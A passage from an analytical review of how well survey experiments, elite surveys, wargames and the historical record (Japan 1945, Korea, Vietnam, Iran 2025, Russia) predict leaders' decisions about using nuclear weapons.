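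Gaps between elites and the public also appear outside the United States. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, in *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes*, found substantial gaps in a survey of British parliamentarians and citizens. Smetana and Onderco (2022), in *Elite-Public Gaps in Attitudes to Nuclear Weapons*, compared 101 members of the Bundestag, Germany's lower house of parliament, with about 2,000 citizens and found gaps on several questions about NATO's nuclear weapons. Elite samples are often about this small because legislators are few and busy. A sample of a hundred has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way on any percentage, and the members who agree to answer may differ from those who don't. Studies like these can show that a large gap exists but can't measure it precisely.

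Military people are not close to a nuclear taboo either. The blog Lawyers, Guns & Money quotes a survey of active-duty American military personnel and veterans around the time of the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in 2025. Both before and during the war, 21% said that nuclear weapons should never be used. The share who would allow them only in "extreme and limited circumstances", and not at the president's discretion, rose from 48% to 61%, while the share giving some other answer fell from about 31% to 18%. The real crisis made respondents more cautious, whereas scenarios that put more soldiers at risk make people less cautious. But the United States was not fighting a costly ground war at the time, so respondents had many reasons to worry about nuclear use and few to want it.

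Elites can be more reluctant than the public and still respond to the same things, in which case public surveys would pass the sensitivity test. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2018 experiment on 588 foreign policy opinion leaders and 1,000 American adults. Participants read that an army had invaded another country, then said whether the United States should send its military to push the invaders out. Half of each sample read that NATO supported the operation, and half that NATO opposed it. The opinion leaders were less supportive than the public when NATO was opposed, but about as supportive when NATO was in favour. The effect of NATO's position did not differ significantly between the two groups.

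That is one condition in a conventional war. Elites and the public plausibly also respond alike to civilian deaths or the odds of success, but an officer who distrusts official estimates of civilian deaths might well respond less to them.

### Whether public opinion moves officials

Elites might do what the public wants even if they disagree with it. In *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019) asked members of the Israeli parliament to consider a crisis and randomly varied what they read about public opinion. The members were more willing to use military force when the public favoured it. They also believed they would suffer heavily politically if they went against the public, which probably explains this effect.

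Later researchers found that public opinion also influences other kinds of elites. Jonathan Chu and Stefano Recchia's *Does Public Opinion Affect the Preferences of Foreign Policy Leaders?* (2022) found an effect on British parliamentarians. Lin-Greenberg's *Soldiers, Pollsters, and International Crises* (2022) found that public opinion affects the advice military officers give politicians on the use of force. The result for officers is more surprising, because they are not elected and their profession expects them to leave politics to civilians. Public opinion could therefore shape a decision before any politician makes it, by changing which options officers recommend.

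In *Atomic Responsiveness*, Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025) ran the first experiment of this kind on nuclear weapons. Their participants were British parliamentarians and government employees in policy roles in Britain and the United States. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025), in each of three scenarios the researchers varied how much of the public supported a nuclear strike.

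In the first-use scenario, Iran has carried out a chemical attack. Participants who read that the public favoured a nuclear strike were significantly more likely to endorse one and to believe that their country would launch one. The effect was consistent across the groups. In the retaliation scenario, where North Korea has carried out a nuclear strike, public opinion influenced British officials but had no statistically significant effect on American officials or British parliamentarians. In the last scenario, participants watched a nuclear crisis between India and Pakistan from outside, and every group found India's threats more credible when the Indian public strongly supported them.

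The researchers suggest that other considerations take over once somebody has broken the nuclear taboo. In Oxford DPIR's *Lauren Sukin publishes new article exploring who really shapes nuclear decision-making*, co-author Lauren Sukin says that strategy and doctrine may then dominate, so the public cannot be relied on as a brake. That is plausible, but the result may have more ordinary explanations. If most participants would retaliate after a nuclear attack whatever the public thought, public support could raise the number who would only slightly. Elite samples are also small, and finding a significant effect in one group but not in another doesn't show that the groups differ.

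It is also unclear why public support changes participants' answers. Legislators may want to please voters, which is how Tomz and colleagues interpret their results. But participants who read that most of the country backs a nuclear strike might instead infer that the situation is very grave, or that the strike is more defensible than it looked. Either explanation would shift answers in the same direction. The difference would show up in a real crisis, where officials have their own intelligence on how grave the situation is and don't need to infer it from public opinion.

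The result for first use challenges the view that surveys of the public are irrelevant to nuclear decisions. Its implications for restraint depend on what the public actually thinks. In most of the experiments on the Iran scenario, about half of respondents approve of a nuclear strike. A prime minister who saw an accurate poll might therefore feel no clear pressure either way, unlike a participant who reads that the public is strongly for or against a strike.

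The study also started an argument about its politics. Florian Eblenkamp, advocacy coordinator at the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), criticised it on social media and then in a policy brief that the Prague centre published in its *Series of policy briefs in response to scholarly article "Atomic Responsiveness"*. Stephen Herzog, another of the study's authors, replied with *Public Opinion, Nuclear Weapon Use, and the Perils of Selective Reading* (2026). He discusses the study's design and interpretation, and what public influence on nuclear decisions means for ideas such as restraint and the taboo. He also argues for keeping analysis separate from advocacy.

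The two sides may be closer on policy than their argument suggests. If public support makes officials readier to use nuclear weapons, campaigners have good reason to dislike headlines about how many people would approve, a worry Pelopidas and Egeland had raised about earlier surveys. But the same finding gives campaigners a reason to think their work matters, because an opposed public should make officials less ready. Sukin advises that public education and messages that reinforce the norm may help restrain governments, and ICAN is unlikely to object to that.

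### What officials think the public wants

All of these experiments tell participants what the public thinks. In a real decision, officials have to find out or guess, and their guesses are poor. Kertzer and colleagues combined seven pairs of surveys from 2004 to 2024, with 4,852 foreign policy leaders and 13,687 members of the American public. The leaders came from the executive branch, Congress, universities, think tanks, the media and interest groups. They estimated what percentage of Americans held a certain view on 24 questions, such as whether to send weapons to Ukraine, and their average estimate was close to the truth on just one. The correlation between public support and the leaders' estimates of it was 0.06, or almost no relationship, compared with 0.58 to 0.82 in similar studies of domestic issues.

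On average, 78% of leaders underestimated public support for policies that involve the United States in the world, and 93% overestimated support for policies that turn it inward. In 2020, for instance, 91% overestimated how many Americans wanted to reduce the country's commitment to NATO. Leaders therefore overestimate how much the public disagrees with them, an error psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. In domestic politics, politicians usually make the opposite error and assume that voters agree with them more than they do.

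To explain the difference, Kertzer and colleagues use a simple model of how people guess the opinions of others. Leaving out random error, it is:

estimate = D × own view + (1 − D) × stereotype

D is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how similar people feel to the group whose views they are guessing. It is close to 1 when they guess what friends think, and they project their own views. When they guess what a distant group thinks, D is close to 0 and they rely on a stereotype. Foreign policy experts tend to see the mass public as unlike themselves and fall back on a stereotype of it as isolationist.

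Suppose 65% of the public supports a military operation, officials' stereotype of the public implies 30% support, and D is 0.2. An official who rates the operation 80 out of 100 will guess 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 30, which is 40%. An official who rates it 10 will guess 26%. Both guesses are too low, although the supporter's is higher. Kertzer and colleagues found this pattern: supporters and opponents of internationalist policies both underestimated how popular the policies were. If leaders had mainly been projecting, the supporters would have guessed too high.

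The NATO experiment also tested whether leaders misjudge public opinion simply because it is hard for everyone to guess. Both samples estimated how many Americans would support the operation, and the elites' estimates were less accurate than the public's. Elites with the strongest isolationist stereotypes underestimated support the most. The pattern held for elected and unelected elites. *Why do opinion leaders misjudge public attitudes* (Busby 2019), which first described the experiment, emphasized that opinion leaders underestimate support for military intervention, particularly when NATO endorses it.

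Public opinion has less effect on decisions when officials' estimates of it respond only weakly to real changes. As a hypothetical example, suppose that an official who comes to believe public support is 10 points higher becomes 3 points more likely to endorse a strike, but that a real 10-point rise in support raises the official's estimate by only 1 point. The real rise then makes the official 0.3 points more likely to endorse the strike, a tenth of the effect that an experiment would report after telling participants the true figure.

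The problem is probably less severe in a nuclear crisis. A president considering a nuclear strike would have pollsters, newspapers and anxious members of Congress to consult. The leaders in these surveys answered without preparation, on subjects such as friendshoring (moving supply chains to allied countries), and few of them were close to the president. But practice doesn't seem to have improved their guesses much. Their guesses were most accurate in 2024, which Kertzer and colleagues attribute mostly to the public moving closer to the leaders' stereotype of it, especially on arming Ukraine.

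None of the 24 questions was about nuclear weapons, and the isolationist stereotype could lead an official to either underestimate or overestimate public support for a nuclear strike. An official who thinks the public is reluctant to use force might expect a strike to be much less popular than the experiments suggest, and so feel more restrained by public opinion than the public's real views warrant. But the Iran scenario offers a nuclear strike as a way to end a war without an invasion, and an official who believes that Americans mostly want out of foreign wars could easily overestimate how many would approve. So even a survey that measured the public's view perfectly could mislead a forecaster about the pressure that officials feel. Kertzer and colleagues advise also measuring what leaders think the public thinks, and this advice applies to nuclear weapons at least as much as to trade.

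Voters can also influence decisions by electing people who share their views, even if officials don't know what those views are. Tomz and colleagues tested this by asking citizens in Israel and the United States to judge parties or candidates whose features varied at random. Security policy mattered about as much as economic and religious policy, and far more than a candidate's gender, race or experience. This kind of influence looks weak for nuclear weapons. If Logan is right that most people rarely think about them, few people will choose a president based on nuclear policy, and candidates will have little reason to say when they would use a nuclear weapon.

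### What players do in wargames

In a political-military wargame, teams of officials read about a crisis and argue over what to do. Another team usually plays the adversary, and referees decide what happens after each round of moves. A questionnaire instead asks one person, working alone, for an opinion on a decision that the researcher has already narrowed to one or two options. The American military ran many political-military wargames during the Cold War with experienced policymakers as players, and the government later declassified the records.

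In *Would US Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly used the records of 26 of these games to test five explanations for why nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945: deterrence, impracticality, fear of setting a precedent, concern for reputation, and ethics. Players seldom used nuclear weapons, and they were reluctant to do so whether or not the adversary had them.

The players' restraint against non-nuclear adversaries is the more informative result because fear of direct nuclear retaliation can't explain it, though they may have feared retaliation from an adversary's nuclear-armed ally. This restraint is also where they differ most from the American public in the Iran scenario. The games therefore agree with Logan's survey of officers, conducted decades later. The two results together are better evidence than either alone because the methods have different weaknesses.

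Some of the difference probably comes from the method, though. A team in a wargame can propose a blockade, more air strikes, a ceasefire or a message through a neutral government, and most of those are easier to agree on than a nuclear strike. The standard Iran survey leaves such options out, as Carpenter and Montgomery complained, and fewer of Schwartz's respondents preferred the strike when the alternative was withdrawal. So nobody can tell from the games alone how much of the players' restraint came from being officials and how much from having other options.

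Games also show reasoning that a questionnaire misses. A player who wants to use a nuclear weapon has to persuade the rest of the team, and those who object have to explain why. Researchers can then search the record for taboo talk, as Tannenwald does with real decisions. Most survey respondents give only a number from 1 to 5. Players also have to deal with the adversary's response over several more rounds, while survey respondents approve of a strike and move on to the next question.

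Players know that nobody dies in a wargame, however, so they might take risks that they would never take with real cities. Or they might behave more responsibly than they would in private, because colleagues and superiors are watching. An anonymous survey avoids that problem. Players may also hold back because a nuclear exchange would wreck the exercise. And since the 26 games had different adversaries, players and scenarios, comparing them can't isolate the effect of any single condition as a survey experiment can.

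Experimental wargames are meant to combine the two methods. Researchers have many people play the same game, randomly change one feature, such as which weapons the players have, and compare the results. Andrew Reddie and Bethany Goldblum used this method to study decisions about nuclear use in *Evidence of the Unthinkable* (2023), with an online game called SIGNAL in which players run rival fictional countries. The design suits Goddard and Larkin's question about small, precise warheads, because researchers can give the warheads to only some players, and opponents can retaliate. But a game must be played many times for random differences to average out, and there are too few generals for that. The players are mostly volunteers, and a volunteer who is trying to win may treat nuclear weapons like any other weapon in the game.

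## How hypothetical answers compare with real choices

External validity is how far a finding holds outside the study, with other people, settings and stakes. Nobody can check it directly for nuclear use, so some researchers have tested whether answers change when an imagined war is made to feel less remote. Others have looked for hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they would do and what they do, on subjects where real choices are plentiful, such as hiring and citizenship.

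### Thinking about casualties first

An audience cost is the approval a leader loses at home by making a threat and then backing down. It matters for restraint because a president who fears it may carry out a threat they would rather drop. To measure it, researchers typically tell one group of respondents that a country has invaded its neighbour and the American president has stayed out, and another group that the president threatened to step in and then did nothing. If 50% of the first group approve of the president and 30% of the second group do, the audience cost is 20 percentage points.

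In *Think Ahead*, Huddleston (2018) repeated a common version of this experiment but first asked some respondents how many casualties they expected. The question lowered support for intervention and substantially reduced the estimated audience cost. That makes sense, since someone who has just estimated the casualties has a reason to forgive a president who backs down.

Huddleston's explanation comes from construal level theory, which holds that people think in concrete detail about things that are close to them and in general terms about things that are remote or hypothetical. They therefore tend to consider the purpose of a hypothetical action and overlook its drawbacks. Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues (2021), in *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, illustrate the abstract and concrete levels with "a nuclear weapon" and "North Korea's Hwasong-14 intercontinental ballistic missile".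 A respondent who reads about sending troops to repel an invader thinks about repelling the invader, and may not think about soldiers dying unless asked.

Many surveys probably widen the gap between hypothetical answers and real choices by asking people to answer as if they were policymakers. *Bringing the Public Back In*, Hall's review of survey experiments on foreign policy, cites evidence that people think more abstractly when they put themselves in someone else's position, which exaggerates their own biases.

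The casualty prompt is not neutral either. A balanced version would also raise the consequences of the invader winning, as the government would in a real crisis. Huddleston's result is good evidence that the standard experiment overstates support for intervention, but weaker evidence of how much.

The correction doesn't apply straightforwardly to nuclear weapons. In the Iran scenario the war has already started, and support for the nuclear strike rose when Slovic and colleagues put more American troops at risk. Neglecting casualties makes people too willing to start a war, but its effect on a choice between two ways of fighting depends on whose deaths they neglect. The Iran scenario also gives both death tolls, so in a sense respondents have already been prompted to consider casualties.

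### Invented countries and real presidents

Many researchers set their hypothetical wars in made-up countries so that respondents' views of real countries such as Iran or Russia don't affect their answers. A study of this practice in *International Studies Quarterly* reviewed 64 articles and found that respondents were often more willing to use force against fictitious countries than against real ones. This fits the psychology of distance, but there is also a simpler reason. A made-up country has no allies, oil or emigrants living nearby, so attacking it seems to have fewer consequences.

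Even when a scenario leaves the country unnamed, some respondents think of a specific one. *Thinking Generically and Specifically in International Relations Survey Experiments* reports that about 20% of respondents in Brazil, China, Sweden, Japan and Ukraine did so despite being encouraged not to. Short descriptions also lead people to guess at what they leave out. According to Political Violence at a Glance's *Survey Format and the Trade-Off Between Internal and External Validity* (2019), respondents who read a short text about an autocracy were the least likely to believe that its population was mostly white and Christian. Their greater willingness to attack it may have come partly from assumptions about race and religion, which the researchers had not meant to vary.

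Brutger and colleagues repeated the laboratory scenario of Press and colleagues. They told respondents that a conventional attack on the laboratory had either a 45% or a 90% chance of success, and measured how much the lower odds raised the preference for a nuclear attack. The country was Syria, Bolivia, the fictitious Malaguay or simply "a foreign country". Some respondents read that the situation was hypothetical, and others read that it was set in the future. Neither the country nor the hypothetical or future framing significantly changed the effect of the odds.

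These results are compatible with the study of invented countries. Brutger and colleagues tested whether a change in the odds shifts opinion by the same amount when the target is Syria as when it is the invented Malaguay. It could do so even if people were more willing to bomb Malaguay whatever the odds. A survey about an invented country may therefore predict the wrong level of support but still predict correctly how much support changes with the odds.

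The finding about the label doesn't show how people would answer if they believed the crisis was real, because everyone in the nuclear experiment knew that no such crisis was happening, whether or not the survey used the word "hypothetical". Brutger and colleagues described a scenario as real in a separate experiment, on politicians' endorsements of an immigration policy, and that made no difference either. But an immigration policy is ordinary news. Nobody has yet found a way to make respondents believe that their country is about to use a nuclear weapon, and an ethics board would presumably reject the attempt.

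The odds of success had less effect on respondents who read the full newspaper-style article that Press and colleagues had used than on those who read a shorter version. Respondents who read more were also less likely to remember the odds afterwards. Hall notes that a survey gives people exactly the facts the researcher cares about, while in 2020 and 2021 a quarter of Americans did not know that their country was still fighting in Afghanistan. Short scenarios therefore probably exaggerate the influence of any single fact on the public. This is less of a concern for a president, who gets the odds in a briefing and has people in the room to repeat them.

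Respondents also have opinions about real leaders that they can't have about invented ones. Hall describes how McDonald repeated a landmark audience-cost experiment with Barack Obama in place of an unnamed Democratic president. The audience cost fell by 14 points and was no longer detectable. Other experiments had implied that presidents who back down lose 22 or 24 points of general approval, which Hall considers unlikely. Foreign policy is only one of the things people judge a president on, and most people have made up their minds about the president long before a crisis.

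A famous name can also make an effect larger. In the immigration experiment by Brutger and colleagues, an endorsement from Donald Trump or Joe Biden moved the other party's supporters further than an endorsement from a fictional politician. The two results are compatible because people already have fixed opinions of a well-known leader, which are hard to lower but strongly influence how they judge the leader's policies.

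### Swiss voters and German employers

Until 2003, some Swiss towns decided by secret ballot whether to give individual immigrants citizenship. Voters received a leaflet briefly describing each applicant and voted on them one at a time. These votes were almost a survey experiment with real consequences, and Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) used them as a benchmark in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*. In 2014 they showed 1,979 citizens of the same towns invented applicants who varied on the same seven characteristics, and compared the effect of each characteristic with its effect in the real votes.

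Origin had the largest effect on the real votes. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were about 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than otherwise similar applicants from the Netherlands. Hainmueller and colleagues tried five ways of presenting the applicants, and repeated one of them with students and staff at a university in Zurich. The errors below are the differences, in percentage points, between the survey's estimates of 21 effects and the effects in the real votes.

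| How respondents saw the applicants | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Two side by side in a table | 2 | 9 |
| Two, described in text | 3 | 15 |
| Two in a table, forced to choose one | 4 | 21 |
| One, described in text | 4 | 17 |
| One, in a table | 5 | 19 |
| Two in a table, forced to choose one (university sample) | 7 | 28 |

The averages slightly overstate how well the surveys matched the real votes, because most characteristics had almost no effect in those votes and a survey can get those right by finding no effect. More impressively, respondents who saw two applicants side by side in a table reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav origin almost exactly. Respondents who read about one applicant at a time showed no statistically detectable penalty, even though that format looked most like the real leaflet.

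Researchers who ran only the last version would have wrongly concluded that Swiss voters hold a norm against discriminating by origin. The conclusion would have seemed plausible because the Swiss constitution contains a rule against such discrimination.

Hainmueller and colleagues think the main reason is effort. When respondents saw one applicant at a time in text, 72% accepted everybody, compared with 56% of those who saw pairs in a table. People who accept everybody can't show a preference, so if 72% do this, the other 28% would have to be 54 points more likely to reject a Turkish applicant than a Dutch one to produce a 15-point gap overall.

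Most of the nuclear experiments give each respondent a single story. In Sagan and Valentino's experiment, the group told of 100,000 deaths and the group told of 2 million answered almost alike, while Slovic and colleagues' respondents, who saw both strikes, distinguished sharply between them. The Swiss evidence suggests that side-by-side answers are the better guide to real choices, and advisers usually give a president several options at once. The same evidence favours Allison and colleagues' paired design over single-story experiments.

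The same respondents passed the sensitivity test, but their answers were much less accurate on the overall rejection rate. The best survey design predicted that voters would reject 21% of the applicants, when they had actually rejected 37%. Only the forced-choice versions came closer, and those fix the rate at 50% by construction.

Conditions in Switzerland were unusually good for a survey because the analysis covered people who said they had voted in such referendums, they got the same information as real voters, and the decision was a simple yes or no. Accuracy dropped quickly when the respondents weren't the people who had made the decision. The university sample gave no penalty to Turkish or Yugoslav applicants and a sizeable one to Germans and Austrians. Using a public survey to predict a president's decision involves the same mismatch between respondents and decision-makers, and probably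 a bigger one.

Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, found that employers' survey answers did not correspond well with their real treatment of nearly identical applicants. They sent 3,002 fictitious applications to German employers who had advertised apprenticeships, and recorded which applicants got an interview or a test. Eight weeks later they asked the same employers to judge the nearly identical applicants in a survey, and 480 completed it. The applicants' ethnic background and education varied at random.

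The survey did no better on education, which is a respectable reason to prefer someone, than on ethnicity, which is illegal to consider, although the researchers had expected it to. Looking only at respondents who put in effort or who showed little tendency to give socially desirable answers did not help either. These results count against the idea that hypothetical bias comes mostly from shame or laziness and that good survey practice will remove it.

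Part of the mismatch has innocent explanations. Only 16% of the employers completed the survey, the person who answered the email may not have been the one who had read the application, and a real applicant competes against whoever else applied that week. Earlier evidence is also mixed. Forster and Neugebauer list four studies that found large disparities between surveys and behaviour, and six, including the Swiss one, that found better agreement on relative effects. The Swiss result is therefore close to the best a survey can do, and it would be unwise to expect a survey about an imagined war to do as well.

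### Harming one to spare others

Participants in experiments on citizenship and hiring don't have to decide whether to hurt anyone. The nearest thing in psychology to a strike that kills some to save others is the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one. Bostyn et al. (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, built a version with live mice. In a laboratory, a student saw two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter said that the five would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. No mouse received a shock.

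Of the 192 students who had the cages in front of them, 16% refused to press the button and do harm, compared with 34% of the 83 who only read about the situation and said what they would do. Bostyn et al. also cite an earlier experiment in which people were more willing to hurt others for money when the choice was real than when it was hypothetical.

The students had earlier rated ten written dilemmas, and their ratings measured how far they approved of harming a few to save more. For the imagined mice, each extra point on the five-point scale went with roughly double the odds of pressing the button (an odds ratio of 2.14). For the real mice, the odds ratio was 1.35, which was not statistically distinguishable from no relationship. Bostyn et al. concluded that answers to hypothetical dilemmas do little to predict behaviour.

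That conclusion is stronger than the data support. Critics objected that the ratings measured what people think is appropriate, which may not match what they do. In reply to doubts about sample size, Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, argued that the real experiment had at least a 97% chance of detecting a relationship as strong as the one in the hypothetical version. But the reported figures imply a margin of error on the 1.35 of roughly 0.7 to 2.7, a range that includes 2.14. The experiment therefore showed neither that ratings predict real behaviour nor that they predict it less well than they predict imagined behaviour. The choice was also not fully real to the students, who were on average 55% sure that no shock would come.

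A later experiment used people instead of mice. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* describes how participants had to either let two people who were working with the researchers receive painful electric shocks or shock a third person instead. An earlier version, *Beyond Hypotheticals*, reports 438 participants. This time, answers to traditional written dilemmas moderately predicted what people did. When participants faced the same choice again, about a third switched, mostly to share out the pain more fairly. The newer study is the better guide because its victims were human and the shocks were real, so the evidence probably supports a moderate link between hypothetical answers and real choices rather than no link.

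Shocking one person to spare two is still very different from the Iran scenario, where the strike kills at least five times as many people as it saves. One finding from the mouse experiment seems more transferable. Students who had approved of sacrificing a few in the written dilemmas pressed the button faster, doubted their decision less and felt less uncomfortable. If that holds for larger decisions, a survey of officials might be better at predicting how much a nuclear order would trouble them than whether they would give it.

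### Iran in June 2025

On 22 June 2025 the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, joining a war that Israel had begun nine days earlier. This is the closest real events have come to Sagan and Valentino's scenario, in which Iran is also the enemy, though the weapons were conventional and no American died in the attack. In an SSRS poll for CNN on 22 and 23 June, 44% of Americans approved of the strikes and 56% disapproved.

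More than half of respondents in the experiment approved of destroying an Iranian city with a nuclear weapon, while fewer than half of poll respondents approved of bombing three nuclear facilities in June 2025. But the experiment's scenario included a ground war and thousands of American lives to save, and neither existed in June 2025. Slovic and colleagues' version without troop deaths is a closer match, and only 13.8% of people chose the smaller nuclear strike in it. The polls mostly show how much of the approval in the experiments depends on the invented scenario.

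Party explains much of the real reaction. In the CNN poll, about 82% of Republicans approved of the strikes and 88% of Democrats disapproved. This gap of about 70 points is three times the gap between the parties on the smaller nuclear strike in Slovic and colleagues' survey. The standard scenario does not name the president, so it leaves out the detail that divided the public most.

Some of the gap reflects loyalty to a president rather than a preference for bombing. The Washington Post polled Americans on 18 June, four days before the strikes, when it was unclear what President Trump would do. Only 25% supported air strikes over Iran's nuclear programme, 45% opposed them and 30% were unsure. Republicans supported them by 47% to 24%. Among those with an opinion, Republican support rose from about 66% before the strikes to 82% after them, and overall support rose from about 36% to 44%. These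 increases are rough because the two polls worded their questions differently. They fit the finding that a well-known politician's endorsement changes people's views, and the partisan split over sending cluster munitions to Ukraine.

For restraint, when the public comes to support an attack matters as much as how many people support it. The 18 June poll showed little demand for an attack, but the president went ahead anyway, and within two days most of his party's voters backed him. This fits Schwartz's argument for the approval question. However, this is a single case from a short conflict with very few American casualties, so it can't show how Republicans would have reacted to the use of a nuclear weapon.

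### Which errors have a predictable direction

Surveys overstate support for starting a war. The casualty prompt and the comparison with invented countries are both evidence of this, and the psychology of distance gives a reason to expect it. The standard experiment also overstates audience costs, which shrank with both the casualty prompt and the switch to a real president. Forecasters can safely lower both estimates, but nobody knows by how much outside these experiments.

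People probably also understate their willingness to do things they feel they shouldn't. Swiss voters rejected more immigrants than the survey predicted, and students were more willing to redirect a shock in practice than on paper. Neither case involves weapons, and in the second, people could disagree about which choice was shameful. The insincere norm-holders that Blair, Chu and Schwartz found suggest the same bias for chemical weapons but not for nuclear ones, so a forecaster can't apply the same correction to every weapon.

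The size of an effect is harder to correct. Short scenarios exaggerate the influence of a fact by showing it to people who might otherwise never have noticed it, while careless respondents shrink the measured effect by giving the same answer to everything. Which error is larger depends on the design. In the Swiss experiment, the single text description hid the most important effect, while in the nuclear experiment, the short version made the effect larger.

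There is no dependable way to estimate real approval of a nuclear strike from hypothetical answers. People who ignore the consequences of a distant war may approve too easily, but the president's party would shift support in either direction by far more than any of the experiments on realism suggest, and the scenario sets how many American lives are at stake. Comparisons between weapons are more reliable, because an error that affects every weapon equally cancels out when one rating is subtracted from another, but pretended disapproval remains because it affects some weapons more than others.

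## The nuclear record

American archives show what leaders weighed when they used the atomic bomb in 1945 and when they considered it in later wars, and pollsters sometimes asked the public about the bomb during the fighting. Researchers can therefore compare public opinion with decisions that had real stakes, though there are few cases and the bomb was used in only one.

### Japan in 1945

In August 1945, according to Gallup (2005), 85% of Americans approved of "using the new atomic bomb on Japanese cities" and 10% disapproved. Gallup has also published a later date for the poll, but both dates fall after the second bombing. The project was secret, so no pollster could have asked beforehand. The poll measured how people reacted to the decision to use the bomb, and probably to victory as well. It played no part in that decision.

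*Moral Character or Character of War?* (Valentino 2016) describes a Roper poll from September 1945 in which 54% thought the United States should have used the two atomic bombs as it did, and 23% wished it had quickly used "many more of them" before Japan could surrender. Another 14% would have dropped the first bomb on an unpopulated area as a warning, and 5% would have dropped none.

Tannenwald calls the government's decision to use the bomb almost a "nondecision", because officials had long assumed that they would use it as soon as it was ready, at first against Germany. The firebombing of cities had already eroded the older rules on sparing civilians, and anyone with doubts had to make the case against using the bomb. Public approval matched the leaders' decision, but almost any theory would have predicted use, because the enemy couldn't retaliate in kind, many Americans were dying in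 the war, and nobody yet thought of the bomb as a special kind of weapon.

That had changed by October 1945, when nearly 70% of Americans believed that nobody should ever use atomic weapons again, according to the National WWII Museum's *Should Atomic Bombs Never Be Used as a Weapon?* Many people must have approved of the bombings and also wanted them to be the last.

### Korea

In August 1950, with North Korean troops driving American-led forces back, Gallup asked Americans whether the United States should use the atom bomb in the war, and 28% said yes while 60% said no. In November 1951, 40% supported using it "on enemy military targets in Korea" and another 10% gave qualified support. The new question specified military targets and asked about United Nations forces, so it is impossible to tell how much of the rise came from people changing their minds. When Gallup asked the 1951 respondents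 an open-ended question about what the country should do next, only 9% mentioned the bomb. Modern experiments also find that more people approve of a nuclear strike than ask for one.

The leaders had mixed reasons for holding back. Tannenwald found that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officers, thought that the stockpile was small and that Europe might need it, that Korea had few useful targets, and that an indecisive strike would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. Other officers disagreed about the targets. The leaders also faced political pressure. When President Truman let slip in November 1950 that atomic weapons were under consideration, the British prime minister hurried to Washington, and diplomats reported complaints that the United States would use such weapons on Asians but not on Europeans. Truman later recalled being unable to "order the slaughter of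 25,000,000" people. But in April 1951, General Matthew Ridgway received authority to make an atomic strike if China launched a major air attack from outside Korea.

President Eisenhower was more willing to use atomic weapons. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 131st Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953), he suggested in February 1953 using tactical atomic weapons on the Kaesong area, which was full of enemy troops. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained that the Soviet Union had succeeded in setting atomic weapons apart from all others, and wanted to "break down this false distinction".

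The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Special Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) records that, at the end of March, Eisenhower admitted there were few good targets but thought using the bomb would be worthwhile if it brought a substantial victory. When an outside adviser urged using "a couple of atomic weapons", Eisenhower replied that this might be right, but that the effect on allies would be very serious because they expected to be the battleground in a nuclear war. He and Dulles agreed that the "tabu" on the weapons had to be destroyed, though Dulles conceded that, as world opinion stood, the United States could not use them.

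These minutes are among the best evidence that a norm can restrain leaders who don't share it. The speakers met in secret and resented the constraint, so they had little reason to invent it. The minutes also show how weak the restraint was. In May 1953 the Council approved a plan for a major attack on China with atomic weapons if peace talks failed. China agreed to acceptable terms a few weeks later. Tannenwald concludes that the taboo prevented a casual use of the bomb and "bought time for other things to happen".

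Eisenhower and Dulles worried mostly about foreign opinion, so even a perfect survey of American voters would have missed the main political obstacle. At the March meeting, another adviser told them that Americans would support an all-out effort in Korea if the talks dragged on. Allied governments were much harder to persuade. According to minutes published by the U.S. State Department, Dulles reported after a conference that December that Britain and France had shown "very stubborn resistance" to any automatic use of atomic weapons, even if the war in Korea restarted.

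### Vietnam

In Vietnam the United States accepted defeat by an enemy that had no nuclear weapons. Tannenwald notes that it dropped conventional bombs there equivalent to dozens of Hiroshimas, and that it had targets for nuclear weapons. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later said that small nuclear weapons could have hit ports, bridges, railways and airfields, quite possibly with fewer deaths than the war caused. Bundy also recalled that fear of Soviet or Chinese nuclear retaliation played very little part in the decision not to use them.

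Civilian officials worried that using nuclear weapons, or invading North Vietnam, would bring China into the war, and that the United States might then have to use more nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs thought the risk was lower and argued that nuclear attacks would be much more likely than conventional ones to stop a Chinese advance. Tannenwald argues that because civilian and military leaders could not agree on the risk, political and moral objections carried more weight, including the damage that using the bomb on Asians again would do to America's standing. Kennedy and Johnson gave nuclear options little serious thought. Nixon explored them more actively and made vague threats, but did not come close to carrying them out.

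The pressure these leaders felt depended on how they expected the public to react, not on actual public opinion, so even a mistaken fear of uproar could restrain them as long as nobody corrected it. Schwartz (2024), in *The Nuclear Taboo Is a Myth*, quotes Nixon's view that using nuclear weapons in Vietnam would have caused a "domestic and international uproar" that damaged American foreign policy everywhere. Schwartz thinks leaders were wrong to expect such hostility abroad, because between 37% and 54% of respondents in his experiments supported nuclear strikes by foreign countries. But he surveyed Americans and Indians in 2021, so his results are weak evidence about Europeans during the Cold War. State Department reports from early 1951 described European opinion on atomic weapons as generally negative, so Truman's officials were probably right about their own time.

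### Russia since 2022

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, President Putin has repeatedly drawn attention to his nuclear arsenal, and Russian commentators have called for strikes on Ukraine's backers. *What the Russian Public Thinks About the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Smetana and Onderco, 2024) cites reporting that the American government believed Russia was on the brink of using a tactical nuclear weapon in late 2022, though Russia did not use one.

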